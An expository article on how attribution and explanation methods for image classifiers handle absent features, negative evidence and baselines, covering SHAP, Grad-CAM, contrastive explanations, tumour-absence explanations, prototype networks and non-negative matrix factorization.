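With a baseline of zero, a negative score always belongs to a present feature that counts against the answer, and a helpful absence doesn't appear. With an average as the baseline, a helpful absence appears as a positive score on the absent feature. But a negative score can now also mean that something useful is missing, as with the setter's snout in the last two rows, which gets −1. Readers need the feature's value to tell these cases apart, and even that may not show which way the feature pushes the output. If a faint trace of spaniel gives p = 0.2, its Shapley value is −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.3, although the trace lowers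 the model's output.

The average also recovers evidence that a network has stored in a bias. The 90% spaniel detector had a weight of 4.4 and fired on half the pictures. When it is silent, its Shapley value is 4.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −2.2, the same evidence we calculated with Bayes' theorem, whereas weight times activation gave zero.

This match depends on how common spaniels are. If only 1% of the pictures contain one, the detector fires on about 11% of them, and the Shapley value of its silence shrinks to about −0.5. The silence is as strong evidence as before, but it is now expected, and a Shapley value measures departure from the expected output. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, this can make the credit for any one absence tiny. If p is 1.5 in one photograph out of 1,000 and zero in the rest, the spaniel's absence is credited with adding 0.0015 points to the setter's score. Averaging only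 over photographs of gundogs would raise that figure considerably. The absence would therefore get more weight in an explanation of why the picture shows a setter rather than another gundog than in an explanation of why it shows a setter rather than anything else.

*DiffCAM* (2025) makes a similar point with an exam. It explains an output by how the input differs from a reference group that the user specifies. In its example, a student fails, and comparison with students who passed attributes the failure mainly to a low reading score. The usual class activation maps, which don't use a reference group, would attribute it to writing.

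Lundberg and Lee define SHAP without assuming that features are independent, but then assume independence to simplify the calculation, which can change the result. Suppose half the photographs show a setter with s = 2 and p = 0, and half show a spaniel with s = 0 and p = 1. The averages are still 1 and 0.5, but now either value reveals the breed. For a setter, whichever feature comes first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 2, so averaging over the two orders gives 0.75 to each, and the absence of a spaniel receives as much credit as the setter's snout. A unit with no connection to the score could receive credit in the same way if its value revealed the breed, which would bring back some of the irrelevant absences that a causal test would have removed.

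### Missing words and black pixels

An attribution method can score an absence only if the input has a place for it. A medical table with a column for chest pain has such a place, even when the entry is "no". A bag of words also has a place for absent words, because it represents a text as a count for every word in a vocabulary.

A simple classifier for film reviews might add 1 for "superb" and subtract 2 for "boring". If 10% of reviews contain "superb" once and 20% contain "boring" once, the average score is −0.3. A review with "superb" and without "boring" scores 1. The Shapley value of "superb" is 1 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.9, and the Shapley value of the absent word "boring" is −2 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.4. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, nearly all the Shapley values for a review would be small values for absent words.

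LIME, an older method, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs while it switches parts of one input on and off. Lundberg and Lee explain that for a bag of words, "on" means the original word count and "off" means zero. The count of an absent word is zero either way, so LIME can't give it any credit. All the methods they compare also satisfy a condition called missingness, under which a feature missing from the original input gets a score of zero. The +0.4 for "boring" doesn't violate this condition, because in SHAP "missing" means that a value is unknown, and a count of zero is a known value.

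Most current language models read a sequence of words or word fragments, and that sequence has no position for a word that isn't in the text. Integrated gradients usually compares each fragment with a vector of zeros, so only fragments in the text can receive scores.

Internal features have a value even when they are inactive, but that may not make an absence easy to find. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. When the researchers inserted sentiment into a text, the scores recovered the signal with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted sentiment, the two results were 0.520 and 0.509, although a readout registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. They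 suggest that the scores missed the deletion because it changes the activation of many features, each by too little to detect.

With photographs, the usual black baseline creates a different problem, because black can be part of the content. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a black image because a classifier's output on it is close to zero, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still gives it as the standard example. Suppose a unit that detects a dog's dark nose computes 1 − x, where x is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. On a black nose, x = 0, which equals the baseline, so the pixel gets an attribution of −1 × (0 − 0) = 0. With a white baseline it gets −1 × (0 − 1) = +1, but then the pixels of white fur get 0.

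*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats every baseline as an assumption about what "missing" means. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, for example, the attributions explain the fine detail. Many image classifiers subtract the average colour from their inputs, so for them a baseline of zero is a uniform grey-brown picture.

None of these baselines contains a spaniel, so attributions computed against them cannot assign credit to a spaniel's absence. If a photograph of a spaniel were the baseline instead, the credit would fall on whatever occupies the same spot in the setter photograph, such as a patch of grass, and the map would not show why the grass counts as evidence for a setter.

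### Maps without minus signs

Many methods discard negative signs, so even a spaniel that is in the image often disappears from the explanation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced an early and influential saliency map, which takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. For a colour photograph, it uses the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. If the gradients for red, green and blue are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the pixel gets 0.3.

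Reporting only the magnitude of a plain gradient makes sense because the sign shows which way a pixel would have to change to raise the score, not whether the pixel supports the answer. For example, brightening a setter's dark nose might lower the score, so the gradient there is negative even though the nose is evidence for a setter. This reason no longer applies once a method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, but many later methods also report only magnitudes.

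Grad-CAM, a popular way of drawing heatmaps for convolutional networks, discards the negative side with a ReLU. For each channel k in the last convolutional layer, it averages the gradient of the class's logit over all positions to get a weight α_k. The map is then

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × A_k)

where A_k is the channel's activation at each position. With the setter and spaniel units as two channels with weights of 1 and −1, the corner with the spaniel's snout would get −1.5, and the ReLU turns this into zero. The corner then looks the same as a blank wall. Grad-CAM's designers wanted to locate the object that the class names, and negative regions usually belong to other objects.

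Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every layer. LRP has variants that treat positive and negative contributions separately. One of them multiplies the positive shares by a factor α and the negative shares by −β, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. Such rules avoid the large scores of opposite sign that the basic rule produces when a unit's total is close to zero. On the photograph with both dogs, α = 2 and β = 1 give the setter's snout +1 and the spaniel's −0.5. With α = 1 and β = 0, the setter's snout gets the whole 0.5 and the spaniel's gets nothing. Both sets of scores add up to 0.5, so the sum doesn't show that the second set omits the spaniel's negative contribution.

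A reader can't tell from a heatmap alone which of these steps produced it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes a reporting checklist on which researchers state whether their scores are signed, absolute or clipped.

### Signs that depend on the output

A feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. Suppose "setter" and "spaniel" start with equal logits, and floppy ears add 0.5 to the setter logit and 1 to the spaniel logit. The probability of "setter" falls from 0.50 to 0.38. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Such features explain why parts of the correct object sometimes have negative scores in an attribution map, even when the method is correct.

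They found that ranking pixels by signed score distorts a common test of attribution methods called ROAR, which removes the highest-scoring pixels from every picture and retrains the network. If accuracy stays high, the method supposedly missed the important pixels. By this standard, many popular methods had done no better than random scores. But the most negative pixels remain after the removal, and they can carry a lot of information about the object. In one example, integrated gradients was used to remove 90% of pixels, and the remaining negative pixels still leaked information about the target object. Removing pixels in order of absolute score instead brought accuracy to 6% below that of random removal. Ignoring the sign is therefore the better choice for finding which pixels are relevant to the task at all.

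The sign of a logit's attribution can even change while every probability stays the same. Suppose the setter's logit is s − p and the spaniel's is p − s. Now add 2p to both:

setter: s − p becomes s + p

spaniel: p − s becomes 3p − s

Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2s − 2p in both networks, so both give "setter" a probability of 0.73 on the photograph with both dogs. But the spaniel's snout has an attribution of −1.5 to the setter's logit in the original network and +1.5 in the altered one. By the definition of encoded absence, the setter's logit in the altered network also no longer encodes the absence of a spaniel, although the two networks classify every picture alike.

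Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, call this sign collapse and consider it a basic flaw of heatmaps like Grad-CAM's. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the underlying problem by adding the same amount to all of a classifier's logits. The Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits became badly distorted and tended to look the same for every class, while the maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

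Both papers alter a network on purpose. Ordinary training often includes a penalty on large weights, which discourages a shared shift of this kind, so networks trained this way may be affected much less. Explaining probabilities would remove the ambiguity, but softmax is nearly flat when the model is confident, so the gradients become too small to use. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems. In both versions of the example, the spaniel's snout contributes −3 to the setter's logit minus the spaniel's logit.

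Oh and Noh instead train a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so that a negative weight means evidence against that class. On a set of car photographs, they measured how far the predicted class's score fell when they gave the network only the highlighted regions. With Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 network, the new layer reduced the drop from 56% to 10%, although one older method did worse with it. They still set the negative weights to zero before drawing the map, because they want it to show only evidence for the class.

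### Letting the classes compete

Another response is to compute a map for each of several classes and compare them. *CASE* (2025) shows why this might be necessary. It measured how much the highest-scoring pixels overlap when a method explains two different labels on the same picture, and found that most of the five methods tested failed to distinguish between competing classes, even very dissimilar ones. *CASE*'s own method subtracts the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network often confuses with it.

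Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, blame the use of logits as the output to explain. A logit's map shows everything that raises the logit, including features that raise other classes' logits just as much. The first version of their paper, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), applies a softmax across the classes' maps at each pixel. If H_c is the pixel's score for class c, its share is

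M_c = e^(H_c / 0.1) / Σ_k e^(H_k / 0.1)

The pixel stays in the map for class c only if its share, M_c, exceeds an equal share by more than 0.01, and its score is then multiplied by M_c. For example, a pixel that scores 0.5 for "setter" and 0.3 for "spaniel" has shares of 0.88 and 0.12, so it stays in the setter map with a score of 0.44 and disappears from the spaniel map. A pixel that scores 0.5 for both disappears from both maps, unless the comparison includes a third class for which it scores much lower.

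To test this, Walter and colleagues combined four photographs into a 2 × 2 grid and measured what share of a class's positive scores fell in the correct quarter. Scores spread evenly over the grid would give a share of 0.25.

| Method | ResNet-50 | With competition | Vision transformer | With competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
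| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

In the final version, competition improved 18 attribution methods on seven types of network, by up to a factor of two. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already used competition between labels to zero out pixels in gradient-times-input maps.

The gains were much smaller on a test that starts from a blurred photograph and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Results rose by only 0.01 or 0.02 on ResNet-50, and several fell on the transformer. Walter and colleagues think the test favours maps that cover the whole object. Their maps for "coffee mug" emphasize the handle, which distinguishes a mug from a beer glass.

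Competition makes a map more specific, but doesn't make it show evidence against a class. Suppose the spaniel's snout in the corner scores −0.5 for "setter" and +0.5 for "spaniel". The snout's share for "setter" is almost zero, so the method erases it from the setter's map instead of marking it as negative. The grid test wouldn't detect the loss, because it counts only positive scores. All the maps come from the same photograph, so if there were no spaniel in the photograph, none of the maps could show one.

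### Scores on pictures of other classes

Hesse and colleagues look for features whose absence supports a class by using pictures where those features are present. Their non-target attribution explains the score for "setter" on pictures of other classes, such as spaniels. If a spaniel's snout lowers that score, it should appear as a negative region. They used this method to show the suppressing motion in their motion detector. It requires no new algorithm, only signed scores and pictures of other classes. For a unit inside the network, it also requires the unit's total before the ReLU.

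In the three experiments where they used the method, Hesse and colleagues checked whether such negative scores reflect real suppression. They computed the scores for an input without the suppressing concept, then added the concept and computed them again. Strongly negative regions appeared only after the concept was added. The comparison was visual, with one input per experiment, and the networks had only two classes.

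More classes require more computation. A standard explanation needs one map per picture, while a full search on ImageNet would need 1,000. With two classes, the extra maps roughly doubled the computation needed for training in one of their experiments. Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding the patches that activate a unit least and then computing maps only for the photographs that contain them. When they tried this on ResNet-50 with ten patches per channel, the negative scores averaged 178.25 in size on the selected photographs and 112.44 on random ones.

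Random photographs produced nearly two-thirds as much negative attribution as photographs chosen for their suppressing content. Some of this may reflect real suppression, since random photographs can contain suppressing features too, but Hesse and colleagues also blame noise in integrated gradients. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) found that variation unrelated to the data often exceeds the signal in gradient maps, and that SHAP and integrated gradients can be even worse. A negative region in a single map is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes an absence.

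The maps also describe the class more than the picture. They can show that spaniel snouts, fire engines or patches of snow tend to lower the setter's score, but not which of their absences mattered in a particular photograph of a setter. Finding that out requires adding each one to the photograph and measuring how far the score falls.

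## How can an explanation name what is missing?

Dhurandhar and colleagues' contrastive explanation method (CEM) automatically searches for the smallest addition to an input that would change the network's answer. This avoids having to add every conceivable object to a photograph to find out which absences mattered. They call the addition a pertinent negative, after doctors' term for a relevant absence, such as that of sputum and chills in a patient with flu. A second search finds the pertinent positive, the smallest part of the input that gets the same answer on its own. The explanation has the form "this is a 3 because these pixels are present and those pixels are absent".

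### The smallest addition that changes the answer

Call the input x and the addition δ, with one number δ_i for each pixel or other input feature. CEM chooses δ to minimize

c × f + β × Σ|δ_i| + Σδ_i² + γ × (reconstruction error of x + δ)

The term f measures how far the original class is ahead of its closest rival:

f = max(score of the original class − highest other score, −κ)

It falls as the gap closes and stops falling once another class leads by κ, a margin the user sets. The two middle terms keep the addition small. Σ|δ_i| pushes negligible changes to exactly zero, so the explanation includes only a few features, and Σδ_i² discourages large changes.

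For example, suppose the setter's logit is s − p and the spaniel's is p − s. On the setter photograph, s = 2 and p = 0, so "setter" leads by 4, and adding δ to p reduces the lead to 4 − 2δ. Dhurandhar and colleagues set β to 0.1 and start with c = 0.1. If κ and γ are zero, the best addition is then 0.05, which is too small to change the answer. When a search fails, they multiply c by 10 and try again. At c = 1 the best addition is 0.95, and at c = 10 it is 2, where the two classes tie. The pertinent negative is therefore a spaniel's snout at a strength of about 2. An input for fire engines stays at zero, because increasing it would add to the penalty without reducing the lead.

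Real image networks take pixels as inputs rather than features such as snouts, and adding a few scattered specks can be enough to change a network's answer. Researchers call images altered in this way adversarial examples, and CEM's search adapts methods for producing them. An explanation such as "It's a 3 because these specks are missing" would be true of the network but useless to most readers.

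The last term is meant to prevent this by using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. One trained on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well and stray specks badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the altered image doesn't look like a digit.

The search for a pertinent positive uses the same terms, but δ is now the part of the input that CEM keeps, and f measures how far the other classes are ahead. In the example, a faint setter's snout with s = 0.1 would be enough for "setter" to lead. Real pertinent positives can be similarly slight. CEM kept only a small piece of the tail of a handwritten 2 when it ran without the autoencoder, though it kept a much thicker tail and more of the curve when the autoencoder was included.

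CEM also needs a value that means "nothing here", much as attribution methods need a baseline. For white digits on black, this value is black, so a pertinent negative can only brighten pixels and a pertinent positive can only remove brightness. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most common pixel value.

### Digits, invoices and brain scans

On the digits, CEM explained the predictions of a network that was 99.4% accurate. For one 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. For a 4, it was a line that would have closed the top and turned it into a 9. Layer-wise relevance propagation left the black background neutral, as expected of a method that assigns no relevance to inactive inputs.

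In the test on invoices, a network learned to predict with 91.6% accuracy whether a large company's approval team had labelled an invoice as low, medium or high risk. Its inputs included warning signs, such as a vendor having only a PO box, and reassuring facts, such as a vendor being registered with the company. Experts then looked at 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level, and judged whether each explanation was suitable.

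| Method | Present features accepted | Absent features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 88.2% | none offered |
| LIME | 86.6% | none offered |

On present features, CEM's lead over layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to about one invoice in 45. The high acceptance of absent features is more interesting. One high-risk invoice had a large amount, a risky type of goods and no street address. CEM's explanation also included two missing features: the vendor was neither registered with the company nor listed in a standard business directory. An expert agreed that either registration or a listing would have lowered the risk somewhat, so their absence helps explain the high-risk result.

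For the brain scans, the input was a table of correlations between the activity of 200 brain regions, and the network had to distinguish 147 autistic people from 146 others. Dhurandhar and colleagues kept only the positive correlations, which makes zero a natural value for "no connection". They examined ten people. For all five whom the network classified as autistic, the missing connections mostly involved the default mode network, a group of regions that is active at rest. For four of those five, the connections that counted as present mostly involved visual regions. The other five people showed the reverse pattern. These results agree with earlier research on autism.

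But the network classified only 61% of people correctly, where guessing would get about 50% right. An explanation can therefore match the medical literature even when the network it describes is often wrong.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also report that adding the pertinent negative changed the network's answer in 100% of cases on all three datasets. The algorithm keeps only additions that change the answer, so this figure shows that the search always found such an addition but doesn't show whether it was the right one.

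### Pertinent negatives as counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different answer. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argue that a search for a pertinent negative is a search for a counterfactual. They write the pertinent negative as

the δ with the smallest Σ|δ_i| such that the classifier's answer for x + δ is y′

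where y′ is the alternative class. If x′ = x + δ, this is the same as finding the closest x′ with the answer y′. For many simpler models, existing algorithms can do this efficiently. CEM comes without such guarantees, and its result can depend heavily on settings like β and γ.

In one example, a bank's model rejects a loan application because the applicant repaid the last loan late, has a second credit card and doesn't earn above a certain amount. The late repayment and the second card are the pertinent positive, and the absence of an income above that amount is the pertinent negative.

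The equivalence holds for their formula, but unlike CEM, the formula allows δ to be negative, so the closest counterfactual may remove a feature instead of adding one. Suppose the setter's lead over the spaniel is 1.1s − p, where s = 2 is the value for the setter's snout and p = 0 is the value for the spaniel's. Erasing the setter's snout would end the lead with a change of 2, while adding a spaniel's snout would require a change of 2.2. The closest counterfactual is therefore the photograph without the setter's snout, and the explanation would not mention spaniels. CEM would report the missing spaniel's snout because it allows only additions.

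Counterfactuals for photographs often swap one feature for another, which makes the effect of the missing feature harder to isolate. If a spaniel's snout replaces the setter's, s falls from 2 to 0 and p rises from 0 to 1.5, so the score s − p drops by 3.5. Losing the old snout accounts for 2 points and adding the new one for 1.5, but the swap reveals only the total. A network that ignored spaniels could also change its answer, because the setter's snout is gone. The swap method that picked out the green pixel had the same problem. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to erase the old snout without adding the new one, and separately add the new one without covering the old.

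Even a pure addition doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence. Suppose the setter's logit is just s and the spaniel's is p. The pertinent negative on the setter photograph is again a spaniel's snout at a strength of 2, yet neither logit has a negative weight. The snout would change the answer by raising the spaniel's logit, as most of the patches pasted into photographs for ResNet-50 seem to have done. Whether the snout raises the spaniel's logit or lowers the setter's may not matter to someone who wants to know why the picture was classified as a setter, but it matters to someone who wants to correct the network, because the two cases require changes to different weights.

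### When the answer is "no tumour"

The search for a pertinent positive can also fail. Artelt and Hammer note that an input with every feature switched off may already get the same answer as the original. The smallest sufficient part of the input then contains no features, and they suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases.

This often happens with medical scans. If a classifier labels even a blank image "no tumour", no part of a healthy scan is needed for that answer. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis (2023)* shows that when a model detects no nodule, the bright regions of the heatmap can lie around the border of the image. This happened both when the thyroid was healthy and when the model had missed a nodule, so the heatmap wouldn't help a doctor tell these cases apart.

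Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a definition from the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event. They judge a set of pixels, with the values it has in the scan, by two probabilities:

- β is the probability that a scan gets the answer "no tumour" if someone sets these pixels to those values.

- α is calculated over the scans that already have those values and get "no tumour". It is the share in which at least one of the pixels belongs to a minimal group whose alteration would change the answer to "tumour".

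Both must be high enough, and no smaller set of pixels may do as well.

This runs into trouble with rare diseases. Suppose a brain has four places where a tumour can occur, and no one has more than one. Among patients with suspected tumours, 25% have one at site A and 5% have one at each of the other three sites. Among the general population, each of these figures is a hundred times smaller. For a classifier that makes no mistakes, β would be:

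| Sites set to healthy values | Suspected patients | General population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| Site A only | 0.85 | 0.9985 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

In the general population, nearly every scan gets "no tumour" whatever anyone does to it, so even one arbitrary pixel can have a high β. Chockler and Halpern show that the pixel's α can be high too. They therefore recommend using scans of patients with suspected tumours and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the likely sites, whereas a lower threshold, such as 0.85, would leave only site A. They compare this to a radiologist who points out the most suspicious region and explains why it isn't a tumour.

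Such an explanation is difficult to compute because most tools rank the pixels by importance and build an explanation from the top of the list. A brain tumour can appear anywhere, so no pixel is an obvious one to rank first. Knowledge about tumours can help. Chockler (2024), the conference version of the same paper, describes a grid of small dark patches, spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them. If the smallest tumour that the model recognizes is 12 pixels across, a spacing of 8 pixels is fine enough. The grid works because tumours look light on these scans. A grid wouldn't explain why a photograph contains no cat, since cats come in many colours.

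*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) turns this line of work into a tool called nito. The paper defines an explanation of absence, also based on actual causality, and presents an algorithm that needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even with proprietary models. The algorithm does most of the computation in advance, using the classifier and a dataset to produce an explanation template. For each new scan, it only projects the template onto the image.

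Nito was tried on several medical datasets to demonstrate its use for solid tumours. A template makes each explanation quick to produce, but probably also makes explanations for different healthy patients similar. A radiologist would say more about a patient whose scan has one doubtful spot.

### Adding a tumour to a healthy scan

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) explain a negative diagnosis by changing the scan until the classifier classifies it as showing a tumour. They consider explanations that mask parts of an image less suitable for scans without a tumour.

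Their algorithm finds the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour" and identifies the pixels responsible for that label. It then marks a small rectangle in the healthy scan and gradually moves the pixels inside it towards the values of the responsible pixels. If the classifier's label doesn't change, the algorithm tries a larger rectangle. Users can also choose the region themselves, for example to check what would make the classifier report a tumour in a place that worries them.

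Kelly and colleagues compared their algorithm with two methods that use image generators. They used 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. A method succeeded if it changed the classifier's answer while keeping the new image within a given distance of the original on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. The better variant of their algorithm succeeded for 85% of the brain scans at a distance of 0.25 and 67% of the skin lesions at a distance of 0.48.

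The generators did better on the skin lesions when larger changes were allowed. But one of them, a generative adversarial network, altered the brain scans drastically. Measured pixel by pixel, the distance between every altered scan and its original was greater than the distance between 99% of pairs of different scans in the dataset. The altered scans were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the network had learned a single way to get the answer "tumour".

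Kelly and colleagues also object that using a generator means explaining one opaque network with another, and the same objection applies to CEM's autoencoder. If the altered scan contains a realistic tumour, a reader can't tell whether the classifier needed a realistic tumour to change its output or whether the generator added the realism. Suppose a pale rectangle is enough to change the output from "no tumour" to "tumour". An autoencoder would steer the search away from the rectangle and towards something that looks like a tumour, which would hide a serious flaw in the classifier.

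I expect a developer would want the rectangle. A patient who asks why the scan is clear is better served by a description of a real kind of tumour that the scan doesn't show, provided the classifier responds to such tumours. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find their images useful.

### Prototype networks that reason by elimination

A prototype network can identify what is missing without a search, because each prototype comes with a patch from a training image. If the prototype for the spaniel's snout scores zero, the explanation can show a picture of that snout with the note "not found". Designers of these networks disagree about whether such absences should count as evidence.

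ProtoPNet and Nauta and colleagues' PIP-Net are designed to rely on parts that are present. *This Looks Like That* describes people as explaining their own classifications in the same way, by pointing to parts that look alike.

Singh and Yow demonstrated NP-ProtoPNet in 2021 on X-rays of patients who might have Covid-19. According to *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), the network combines positive and negative reasoning equally and can reject a class because the image contains nothing like that class's prototypes.

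The same review warns that the negative part can take over. As a simplified example, suppose similarity can be negative, and the logit for a class is the image's similarity to that class minus its similarity to every other class. An image has a similarity of 0.5 to class D and −3 to each of A, B and C. The logit for D is

0.5 − (−3 − 3 − 3) = 9.5

and 9 of those 9.5 points come from what the image doesn't look like. The logit for A is −3 − (−3 − 3 + 0.5) = 2.5, so D wins easily on a weak resemblance. Elimination of this kind is reasonable if the correct answer must be one of the four. If the image shows a fifth disease, the network may still choose D with confidence, whereas a scoring sheet without deductions would show only the 0.5.

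The reported accuracies don't show which design is better. A single ProtoPNet came close to ordinary networks in accuracy, and several combined were on par with some of the best models of the time. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) credits NP-ProtoPNet's negative reasoning with improving classification, but NP-ProtoPNet also has a fixed last layer, while ProtoPNet adjusts its last layer in training. A fair test would train the same network on the same images with and without negative weights.

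### Which absences to mention

Since every input lacks endlessly many things, each of these approaches needs some way to choose among them.

| Approach | What limits the absences |
|---|---|
| CEM | The closest other class, and a value that means "nothing here" |
| Counterfactuals in Artelt and Hammer | An alternative class chosen in advance |
| Causal definition in Chockler and Halpern | A distribution of images, and thresholds for α and β |
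| nito | A template computed from the classifier and a dataset |
| Altered scans in Kelly and colleagues | The most similar positive scan, and a region of the image |
| Prototype networks | The prototypes learned in training |

Philosophers call the alternative in a "why this rather than that" question the foil. CEM chooses the foil automatically. One invoice was medium risk because the vendor was registered but the goods were risky. CEM reported that the vendor was not on a government list of forbidden parties, which explains why the risk wasn't high. A vendor who wanted to know why the risk wasn't low would need a different pertinent negative, which CEM didn't supply because "high" was closer. Dhurandhar and colleagues see this as an advantage because it produces the shortest explanation without the user having to name a foil. But a reader who doesn't know the foil can easily mistake the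 answer to one question for the answer to another.

They expect pertinent negatives to help most when the classes are similar, as with flu and pneumonia. A picture of a microwave lacks so many features of an aeroplane that listing them would overwhelm the reader, and the features that are present are probably enough to explain the label.

Using a distribution of images avoids the need for a single foil, but the tumour example shows that the explanation then depends heavily on whose scans the distribution includes. The method that alters scans has a similar weakness, because if its reference set contains few examples of a type of tumour, it has few pixel values of that type to try.

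The invoices were the easiest case because people had already listed the warning signs to look for. Every invoice had an entry for each sign, so each absence had a name and an expert could judge it. But CEM could not report the absence of anything outside the list. If the company had not listed tax havens as a warning sign, for example, CEM could never have reported that a vendor's bank account wasn't in one.

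## What does non-negative matrix factorization gain and lose by forbidding subtraction?

An invoice comes with a list of named features, but a photograph doesn't. Researchers can build such a list from a network's activations, and a popular tool for this is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which describes each picture as a sum of parts and never subtracts one. People seem to recognize these parts more easily than the components of a method that allows subtraction. But a list of positive amounts can't show that a part counts against the network's answer.

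### Adding up parts

NMF starts from a table A of non-negative numbers. For a neural network, each row is a picture and each column is a neuron. The method approximates A as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ U × W

Each row of W is a part, described by how active each neuron is when the part is present. Each row of U lists how much of each part one picture contains. NMF looks for the two tables that minimize the squared error

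Σ (A_ij − (UW)_ij)²

without using a negative number in either.

Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, start with positive numbers and improve the two tables in turn. With the letters used here, their rules are

U_ik ← U_ik × (A Wᵀ)_ik / (U W Wᵀ)_ik

W_kj ← W_kj × (Uᵀ A)_kj / (Uᵀ U W)_kj

where T swaps a table's rows and columns. In the rule for U, the numerator measures how well part k matches the real picture, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. For example, suppose the parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the picture is (1, 1), and the current amounts are 0.5 and 2. The ratios are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/2 = 0.5, so both amounts become 1, which is correct.

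The update multiplies each entry by a ratio built from sums and products of non-negative numbers, so no entry can become negative. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a small correction at each step, which could make an entry negative. Lee and Seung show that their rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, chosen so that the update becomes a multiplication. They also prove that the error never rises, because each update moves to the lowest point of a simpler curve that touches the error at the current values and lies on or above it everywhere else. The procedure can still stop at a solution that is the best only among nearby ones.

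They had first demonstrated the method two years earlier on 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels. NMF found 49 parts, many of which looked like mouths, noses and other pieces of a face. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and allows negative numbers. It produced distorted whole faces that partly cancel one another when added.

Suppose one neuron detects a dog's snout and another detects its tail, and three pictures produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). PCA subtracts the average, (0.67, 0.67). Its first component is then the contrast (1, −1), snout minus tail, which accounts for 75% of the variance, and its second is (1, 1). NMF can instead use the parts (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the snout and the tail.

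| Picture | PCA: amount of (1, −1) | PCA: amount of (1, 1) | NMF: snout | NMF: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout only | +0.50 | −0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| Tail only | −0.50 | −0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | +0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods rebuild the pictures exactly, but NMF's output is easier to read for someone interested in absences. A zero in NMF means that the part is absent, while the picture with both parts scores zero on PCA's contrast even though nothing is missing from it.

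NMF still needs something like subtraction to work out how much of each part a picture contains. Suppose the parts are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the picture is (1, 1). The part (1, 0) matches the picture's first number, but its amount should be zero because (1, 1) already accounts for that number. The denominator of the update rule includes the amount of (1, 1), which pushes the amount of (1, 0) down. A neural network that computed these amounts would need inhibitory connections between the parts.

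### Why NMF needs pictures with something missing

Adding 0.5 to every number in the example gives (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The parts (1, 0) and (0, 1) still rebuild the pictures exactly, but so do (3, 1) and (1, 3) and infinitely many pairs in between. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, show that this ambiguity arises whenever every number in the table is above zero.

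They also prove that the answer is unique, apart from the order and scale of the parts, if each picture is a sum of parts, each part has a pixel that no other part uses, and the parts appear in every possible combination. The proof relies on the pictures that lack a given part. In the original example, the picture without a tail shows that the snout is a separate part.

They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a torso and four limbs, where each limb is in one of four positions. NMF found all 16 combinations of limb and position. It didn't separate out the torso, which is in every drawing, and faint copies of the torso appeared in several of the limb parts it learned.

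Photographs of real objects rarely meet such conditions, especially if they show the object from very different angles. Activations after a ReLU contain zeros, which helps but does not guarantee a unique factorization.

### How CRAFT turns activations into concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses NMF to explain image classifiers. It starts with the pictures that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not. It cuts these pictures into crops, enlarges each crop to the network's input size, and records the activations in a late layer. In a convolutional network, it averages each channel over all positions. The method assumes that the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

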